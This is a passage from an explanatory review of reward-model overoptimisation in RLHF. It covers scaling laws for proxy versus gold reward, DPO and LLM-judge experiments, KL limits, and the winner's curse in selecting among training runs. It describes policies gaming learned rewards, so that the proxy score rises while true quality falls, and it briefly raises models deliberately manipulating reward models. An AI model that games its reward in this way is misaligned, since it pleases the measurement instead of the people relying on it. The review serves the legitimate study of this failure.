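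Accuracy on human preference comparisons best predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Among these top models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the outcome, so picking the model with the highest RewardBench score could have given a worse result than picking at random.

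The 0.77 correlation calls for some caution. With nine reward models, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked this metric after comparing many. The test comparisons came from the same website as the final votes, which favours a close match. DPO also trained each policy on a fixed set of responses from the starting model, so the reward models never scored what the policy produced later. The researchers warn that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

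### Accuracy depends on whose responses are compared

A reward model's accuracy depends on which policy produced the responses. In the South African example, the reward model's only mistake is to rank the evasive answer above the other two. The starting model evades only 1% of the time, and the reward model correctly ranks 96% of pairs of different responses drawn from it. Accuracy falls to 84% on pairs from the ideal policy for β = 1, to 48% for β = 0.5, and close to zero for β = 0.1, where almost every pair includes an evasive answer. It falls because training has moved the policy towards responses that the same reward model ranks incorrectly.

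*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces this in a small simulation, where each action is a point in a square and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate on the first policy's actions but became less accurate as the policy changed, while the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on comparisons typical of the current policy largely solved the problem, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The network was probably too small to be accurate everywhere at once, so the simulation is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens.

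Razin and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They used a strong public reward model as the gold standard and trained five weaker reward models to guide a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The five differed in how many of their training comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models.

| Comparisons using the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Variance of the scores |
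|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A developer who tested these reward models only on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons would choose the last one, which is the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. The researchers found that reward models of this kind gave poor results.

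Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on the policy's own responses. The test's correlation with the outcome rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. This may be because the test responses came from the model before training, and so didn't include the ones that training would later favour. Another result fits this explanation: for PPO, the most informative comparisons were those in which the preferred response already ranked near the top by the gold reward, as a successful policy's responses would.

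Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to predict results better than the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unseen questions from real users. The team tested more than 100 reward models. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, where the reward model scores only responses from the starting model. For PPO, the benchmark score was helpful but not enough for choosing a reward model. Performance could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the right one to use.

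### Accuracy ignores the spread of scores and the size of errors

Preference accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 1, 1.01 and 3. If the policy almost always produces one of the first two, the second reward model gives it very little to learn from.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their result depends on the variance of the learned reward across the policy's responses, which also determines how fast the ideal policy's reward rises as the KL penalty weakens. The time training needs to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance eight times smaller doubles the minimum time, all else being equal.

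To test the theory, they moved the gold reward's scores closer together without changing how it ranked the responses. The resulting reward model was still perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111, on the same scale as the table above. Over the same training period, it improved the policy less than several inaccurate reward models did. Even the unaltered gold reward, with a variance of 0.256, improved the policy more slowly than one of the inaccurate models for the first couple of epochs. The order changed with longer training, because policies trained on inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse. The best reward model therefore depends partly on when training stops, which the developer also has to choose.

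This may explain the accuracy paradox. In two of the three tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, the reward model that led to the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one.

High variance alone is not enough either. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several starting policies. The highest-variance model raised the learned reward the most for every policy, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best choice among the other three varied by policy. For the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, an average of accuracy and variance predicted the early gain in gold reward better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. However, this result rests on very few reward models.

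Errors also differ in how much they matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified policy in which each response has its own adjustable weight, or logit. Training changes this weight at a rate of

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

In the South African example, the starting model's average score is 1.41. The name with advice has a probability of 0.39 and a score of 2, which gives a rate of 0.23. The evasive answer has a higher score, 3, but a probability of only 0.01, so its rate is 0.016, about one-fourteenth as large. So the reward model's worst error has almost no effect at first, and early training makes the policy better.

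The researchers prove that errors on rare responses do little harm, but only under a condition that gets stricter as training goes on. The guarantee lasts longer for rarer responses. Giving a bad response the wrong low score is also harmless, since training avoids any response that scores below average. An error can even help if it wrongly gives a low score to a common, mediocre response. If that response instead scores above average, it can take probability that would otherwise go to a rarer and better one, and training can stall there for a long time.

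Preference accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues therefore designed versions of it that account for how much each wrong ranking would harm the policy in question. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

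## How true quality changes as the learned reward rises

A developer can't tell from validation reward or preference accuracy when true quality has peaked, but could still stop in about the right place if the peak always came at a predictable distance from the starting model. Looking for such a pattern requires measuring true quality many times along many runs, which is too expensive with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made it affordable by replacing the raters with a model, in an OpenAI study that later work on overoptimisation still builds on.

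### A model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as true quality. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model's score, the learned reward, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model supplied the labels, as people would in a real project, but the policy never trained on its scores directly.

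One test question was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the small reward model's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, and both models scored it fairly high. Scores on single questions are this erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

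### Two formulas for the gold reward

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the gold scores. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in most of these experiments. Roughly, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further drift counteracts that improvement.

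True quality peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The bracketed term equals β at that point, so the height is β·e^(α/β − 1).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting model. The researchers chose it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

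### A worked curve

Suppose five reinforcement learning runs follow the second formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and end at different distances from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward, but it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. The last column assumes the learned reward equals 1.2d.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward | Learned reward (assumed) |
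|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 2.40 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 3.26 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 | 4.80 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 6.00 |

A developer who selects by learned reward picks the run at 25 nats. Its learned reward is five times that of the run at 1 nat, but its gold reward is slightly lower. It is still better than the starting model, and would remain so until about 55 nats.

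The curve is flat near its peak, and any run that stops between 4 and 16 nats gets at least 90% of the best gold reward. A rough estimate of the peak's location would therefore be enough, but the location is very sensitive to the coefficients. The peak is at 20 nats with β = 0.4 and at 3.8 nats with β = 0.6. If a developer assumed 0.4 when the true value was 0.6, and stopped at 20 nats, the gold reward would be 0.45 out of a possible 1.17. Estimating β requires gold scores, which this developer doesn't have.

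### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher with a larger reward model. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

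The experiment also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. The conditions were favourable for using held-out loss to predict this, because the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons and had noiseless labels.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between learned and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

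Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did to produce the same improvement and the same deterioration in true quality, so a KL limit that worked for best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning much too early. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 10 nats for 60,000 samples.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the policy's KL from the starting model, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given KL, so a developer using learned reward to compare runs at equal KL would prefer the penalised run, even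 though its gold reward would be no higher.

If this result held generally, setting the penalty and the stopping point would be a single choice about how far to let the policy move. The researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the other settings. They mostly used default values for PPO, and they don't know why PPO's own limit on step size seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

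### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not by itself produce a peak. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among responses with a given learned reward, the expected gold reward above average is then

(learned reward above average) × variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

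If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, three quarters of every gain in learned reward is a gain in gold reward. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but the policy with the highest learned reward is still the best one, so a developer could safely use it to select a policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They think α reflects the loss from noise and β reflects this failure to extrapolate. This interpretation is plausible because β falls as reward models get larger, but they didn't test it separately.

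The decline depends on the kind of error, so it may not happen at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all off by the same constant causes no decline. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among responses without further training. With these methods, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. If it falls from the start, the best choice is to keep the starting model unchanged, but choosing settings by the learned reward would never lead to that choice.

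Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·log k to the gold reward. In the worked example, reaching 25 nats in two rounds would give a gold reward of 2.71 instead of 0.98. They did not test this extrapolation, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round. It supports the suggestion by Llama 2's developers that repeated updates kept their reward models in line with human preferences. But each round needs labellers who can still judge the policy's responses.

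The design measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. It does not measure errors the large model shares with its human labellers, and agreement between the two models would not reveal them. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution against extrapolating the formulas to systems that can.

### Methods without a separate reward model

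DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of the KL penalty coefficient for each method and measured quality by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

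Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so these results don't show which of the two formulas is better. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points.

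A DPO policy's implicit reward can't show where true quality peaks. This reward is the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, so its average over the policy's own responses is the coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference model. Among runs with the same coefficient, choosing the policy with the highest average reward therefore means choosing the one that has moved furthest from the reference model.

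Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences, or the training objective's loss, was related to the win rate. Among models of the same size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate.

Policies of very different quality can have the same loss, as a small example shows. Suppose the starting model gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and the dataset has two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, and is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even though C appears in neither comparison. The same can happen with a large dataset, because it still covers only a tiny share of possible responses.

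### When the judge is a language model

Several experiments in 2026, including the mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues described above, found the same divergence with AI judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, which has no answer key. They built their gold judge from Qwen3-32B using 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that had more votes treated as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 22,000 pairs of stories labelled by the gold judge.

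In training, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the small judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled new stories and had both judges compare them, which gave each version of the policy one Elo rating from the small judge and another from the gold judge.

For a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size, the gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320. By step 460 it had fallen to 502, while the rating from the policy's own judge had risen from 1808 to 1972. The researchers fitted the two scales separately, so ratings can be compared only within each scale. By the usual Elo formula, the later version would win about 72% of comparisons with the earlier one under the policy's own judge, but about 15% under the gold judge. Single readings are noisy, since the gold rating was 577 at step 450, but the noise is much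 smaller than the fall.

That judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Judges that answered directly were less accurate on held-out comparisons, but they led to a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. Policies trained with them also lost fewer points between the peak and the end, an average of 60 compared with 130. Training the reasoning judge longer didn't always help, as a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference between them.

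Raychev and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern when they used a judge that answered directly. Of the five KL penalty coefficients they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest gave the best gold rating. Learned reward provably favours weak penalties, so using it to choose the penalty introduces a bias in that direction, but here the bias would have done no harm. The runs lasted only 260 steps, and the gold rating might have fallen with more training.

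Larger policies declined sooner under the reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. A developer who copied the number of steps from a smaller policy could therefore train a larger one for much too long. Gao and colleagues found that policy size has little effect on where the peak falls, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they measured distance in KL rather than steps, and the KL records for the story-writing runs are too heavily processed to compare.

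The gold judge is a doubtful measure of good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same line. When a different, much larger judge compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it chose those from policies trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The ratings still show that a policy's score from the gold judge, which labelled the data, can fall while its score from the judge trained on those labels rises.

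Rubrics, which break a judgement into a list of criteria, don't prevent true quality from falling as the learned reward rises. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### Setting a KL limit from the amount of data

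Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, which stands for how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, they prove that

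gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling has the same square-root growth, since the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean and the KL divergence is about log n nats.

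The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing among them gains nothing on average. Even a policy with no KL limit can therefore do no better than choosing the best of those 2pM responses, and its expected advantage is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses ranks the whole set and produces a dataset that comes within a constant factor of the bound. The same growth rate holds when the labels are noisy.

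Under this rule, more data raises the ceiling very slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 3.90 to 4.45. Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the limit K in line with log(pM), because a smaller limit leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Taken literally, their advice raises K by only about 0.7 nats when the data doubles.

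The theory doesn't predict a decline in true quality. In its construction, the reward model gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so loosening the limit may stop improving the policy but can't make it worse on average. The risk in exceeding the limit comes from real reward models, which also give confident scores to responses for which the data provide little information.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they looked for the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach, then did the same after reweighting the responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

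For the smallest reward model with exact labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better than √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart in this range because multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but it doesn't establish the exact formula for the smallest reward model.

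The rule also doesn't give a developer a stopping point. The experiment located each peak by scoring the candidates with the gold model and keeping the best n. The fits describe the peak's height, not whether its location follows log(pM). A developer without a gold model knows neither p nor the constant that links K to log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 if p is 1 and 6.9 if p is 1%. The rule is more useful for adjusting a limit that a trusted evaluator has already checked. Ten times as much data of the same kind would suggest a limit about 2.3 nats higher. Even this needs testing, because the experiment used no trained policies or human preferences.

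Even a well-chosen KL limit can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose it gives a score of 1,000 to a useless response that the starting model produces once in a million samples. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the starting model, but its average learned reward is about 10 higher. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, and concludes that neither a KL penalty nor a KL cap reliably protects against them. Whether training finds these policies depends on how it proceeds. A bounded reward, such as the one in direct RLAIF, removes the danger.

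## What picking the best of many runs adds to the error

The formulas in the previous section describe how one policy changes during training. Tuning compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest score. This adds an error called selection bias, because the winner's score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

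### Twenty runs with equal parts quality and error

Suppose a developer trains 20 policies whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each policy's score is its true quality plus an independent standard normal error, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the top score averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64.

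Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the top score, or 1.32. Picking the top-scoring run therefore gives an average true quality of 1.32, compared with 0 for a run picked at random and 1.87 for the truly best run, which a perfect evaluator would pick.

More generally, let m be the average highest value among n standard normal draws, and let s_q and s_e be the standard deviations of quality and error. Then

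winner's true quality = m · s_q² / √(s_q² + s_e²), and winner's error = m · s_e² / √(s_q² + s_e²).

| Runs | Top score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error | Quality of the truly best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 250 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.82 |

Trying more runs leads to a better policy and a more exaggerated score. The 250 checkpoints from 25 runs in the earlier example would behave like fewer than 250 independent draws, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their quality and error.

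How much a developer gains from extra runs also depends on the training method. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, use a formula for this that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If a researcher has measured the true quality of N runs and sorted them from worst (V₁) to best (V_N), the expected best of b random picks is

Σ Vᵢ · [ (i/N)^b − ((i−1)/N)^b ].

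The bracketed term is the probability that run i is the best of the b picks. On a simulated robot called Hopper, a simple method that imitates recorded actions averaged 1,794 for one randomly chosen policy and reached 2,179 as the best of three. A more elaborate method averaged 1,773 for one policy but reached 2,832 as the best of 30. The elaborate method looked better only when more than four policies could be tested.

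### When a higher score goes with lower quality

Independent errors make the score misleading but still useful. In RLHF, the errors are often not independent, because overoptimisation raises the error as quality falls. If ρ is the correlation between quality and error across the candidates, then

winner's true quality = m · (s_q² + ρ · s_q · s_e) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Selection does harm when the term in brackets is negative, which requires the error to vary more than the quality and to be negatively correlated with it. For example, suppose s_q is 1, s_e is 2 and ρ is −0.8. The term in brackets is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.34. The best-scoring of 20 runs has an average score of 2.51 but an average true quality of −0.84, so the developer would do better to pick at random. With 250 runs, the winner's average true quality falls to −1.26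 because the larger search finds policies with larger errors.

The choice of candidates, as well as the reward model, determines which case applies. On the earlier overoptimisation curve, runs with more learned reward are better up to a KL divergence of about 7 nats and worse beyond that. A developer who compares learning rates at a small, fixed KL divergence is probably closer to the case of independent errors. One who compares penalty strengths or stopping points may include many candidates past the peak, and those will get higher scores.

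### Noise and systematic error

The error in a validation reward has two parts. Sampling noise arises because the developer scores a limited number of responses to a limited number of prompts. If individual response scores have a standard deviation of 1, the noise in an average over N prompts has a standard deviation of 1/√N. Systematic error is the amount by which the reward model would overrate or underrate the policy no matter how many prompts the developer scored.

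Suppose again that there are 20 policies, but now true quality and systematic error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest true quality among the 20 averages 0.187.

| Validation prompts | Standard deviation of noise | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.271 | 0.129 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.265 | 0.132 |
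| Unlimited | 0 | 0.264 | 0.132 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts improves the chosen policy by 0.021, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 improves it by only 0.003. If the reward model had no systematic error, 1,000 prompts would be enough to reach 0.178.

Scoring the winning run again on new prompts corrects its reported score for noise, because the new noise did not affect which run was chosen. With 100 prompts, the winner's score would drop from 0.323 to about 0.216 on average. That is still twice its true quality, because the reward model makes the same systematic error on the new prompts.

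The number of candidates has little effect on how many prompts the developer needs. For scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts one policy's average within 0.043 of its long-run value with 95% confidence. For the same confidence that all of 250 policies' averages are within the margin, the margin rises to 0.068. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, note that this increase grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, and they consider it negligible in ordinary tuning.

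Unlike noise in scoring, a lucky random seed produces a checkpoint that really is better. A developer who keeps that checkpoint keeps the benefit, but loses it when reusing only the settings, for example to train a larger model. Choosing settings for reuse therefore requires several runs of each combination.

### Selecting with labels from the training source

Research on weakly supervised learning has directly tested choosing settings with flawed labels. Weakly supervised learning trains a classifier on error-prone ("weak") labels, often produced by simple rules such as keyword matching. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) re-examined five methods on eight English datasets, with tasks such as identifying the topic of a news article or the names in a sentence. They chose each method's settings, including when to stop training, in three ways: by accuracy on correctly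 labelled validation examples, by accuracy on the same examples with weak labels, or at random.

When settings were chosen using correct validation labels, every method was more accurate than the weak labels it had learned from. Choosing them with weak validation labels worked no better than picking settings at random, and the methods barely beat the weak labels. The weak validation set is similar to a validation reward because the examples are new but the judgements come from the same source as in training. In terms of the formulas above, the weak validation score was almost unrelated to true quality among the candidates.

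Since the methods needed correct labels anyway, the researchers tried training on those labels directly. In almost all cases, ordinary fine-tuning on the validation set beat the weakly supervised methods that had used that set for validation. Fine-tuning didn't need a separate validation set because the researchers used fixed settings and reported results from the last training step. The weakly supervised methods kept an advantage mainly when correct labels were extremely scarce.

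Combining the two sources also worked. The researchers trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The simplest method, plain fine-tuning in both stages, did as well as or better than the sophisticated ones. The correct labels helped most when many of them contradicted the weak labels, and accuracy dropped substantially when more than 70% of them agreed with the weak labels. A developer with a few expert judgements may likewise learn most from the comparisons on which the experts and the reward model disagree.

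The results carry over to RLHF only in part. Most of the weak labels came from rules such as regular expressions, whose mistakes are probably cruder than a reward model's. A classifier also chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a policy can produce new responses that its reward model overrates. In these experiments, selecting settings with weak labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, but selecting by learned reward could do worse than random because it consistently favours weak penalties and late checkpoints. The advice to train on correct labels is also less certain for RLHF, because adding a few hundred expert comparisons to the tens of thousands that a reward model learns from might change little.

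As a possible way around the problem, Zhu and colleagues mention that a developer who knows what share of the training labels is wrong can use that figure to set some hyperparameters without correct labels for individual examples. In RLHF, repeated labelling could show how often people disagree, but it would not reveal the mistakes they all make.

### Ranking policies in offline reinforcement learning

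Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, such as a robot controller, from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, because trying out new policies is expensive or dangerous. Like RLHF developers who lack a trusted evaluator, developers who use it can train many policies but can't test them. Many methods also train a critic, a model that estimates the total reward the policy will earn. The critic's average estimate is an obvious score for choosing between policies.

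Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated control tasks. They trained 256 policies per task and ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its true value. The critics overestimated on every task, by an amount that depended on how training had used them:

| Method | Role of the critic in training | Overestimation |
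|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None; the policy imitates the logged actions | Smallest |
| Critic-regularised regression | The policy imitates the logged actions, with more weight on those the critic rates highly | Medium |
| D4PG | The policy maximises the critic's estimate freely | Largest |

On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies looked like the best of the three groups by the critics' estimates but were actually the worst. The error had grown with optimisation, as in the harmful example above.

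Paine and colleagues had more success with fitted Q evaluation, which freezes a finished policy and trains a new critic for it on the same log. This greatly reduced the overestimation. For policies from the two methods that imitate logged actions, the rank correlation between the new estimates and true value was above 0.9 on most tasks, but it remained low for D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks. They concluded that choosing settings from logged data alone is "within reach", and recommended training methods that keep the policy close to the data.

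The new critic has its own settings, however, such as its size and learning rate. The researchers used default values, checked only the number of training steps, and left the rest as an open problem. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation", because a developer must tune the evaluator before using it to tune the policy.

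Their alternative tests whether a critic's estimates are consistent with the log. The estimated value of an action should equal, on average, the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next step. Single outcomes are too random to test this reliably, so the method averages outcomes over groups of logged actions. It takes two critics at a time and groups actions that have nearly the same value as one another under each critic. A critic's final score is its worst inconsistency across all such pairings. The method automatically sets how finely to group the actions.

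On Atari games, the method sometimes needed only a twentieth as much data as fitted Q evaluation. It worked less well in tasks with continuous actions, where the critics were often poor. Zhang and Jiang therefore trained new critics with several evaluation methods and used their test to choose among them. This leaves the developer few settings, if any, to choose.

Liu and colleagues later proved that choosing the best policy is, in the worst case, as hard as measuring the value of a single policy. They show that any reliable selection method can be used to measure a policy's value. They add a choice at the start of the task between a fixed reward and following the policy, then run the selection method to see which option it picks. If it picks the policy, they raise the reward, and if it picks the reward, they lower it. Each run halves the range of possible values, so a few runs are enough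 to find the policy's value.

Measuring a policy's value can require an enormous amount of data, so choosing between policies can too. With A possible actions, H steps and a tolerated error of ε, the number of logged episodes needed in the worst case grows at least roughly in proportion to A^(H−1)/ε². Some cases are much easier. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct.

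In the same paper, the researchers trained 90 policies on Atari data with conservative Q-learning, a method that discourages high value estimates for actions missing from the data. Fitted Q evaluation ranked the policies poorly, although nobody had designed the data to be difficult, so conservative training does not guarantee a reliable ranking. The policies differed in the number of training steps and the strength of the conservatism, the closest counterparts to the stopping point and β in RLHF.

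RLHF is easier than offline reinforcement learning in one respect, because the reward model scores a whole response at once and the developer doesn't have to estimate what happens over a long series of later steps. The horizon H is therefore 1, and the exponential term in the bound disappears. Estimating the reward of an unfamiliar response is still hard, and data about other responses helps only if their quality is related to the quality of the unfamiliar one.

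RLHF is also harder because preference comparisons contain the labellers' mistakes, and a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly reproduces those mistakes. The logged rewards in these experiments were the true rewards, so a perfect evaluator would recover a policy's true value.

The two proposed remedies are also much less useful in a one-step problem. Fitting a new critic amounts to training another reward model on the same comparisons, and the consistency test has nothing to check because a finished response has no next step. The finding that scores are least reliable for policies that have optimised them freely still applies. The circularity also remains, as in the debate experiments described earlier, where the critic that protected the judge needed its own word limit.

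### Early stopping under a weak supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also includes an experiment much closer to RLHF than its language tasks. In it, strong models learned to predict human preferences from a weaker model's labels. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap than training for a full epoch.

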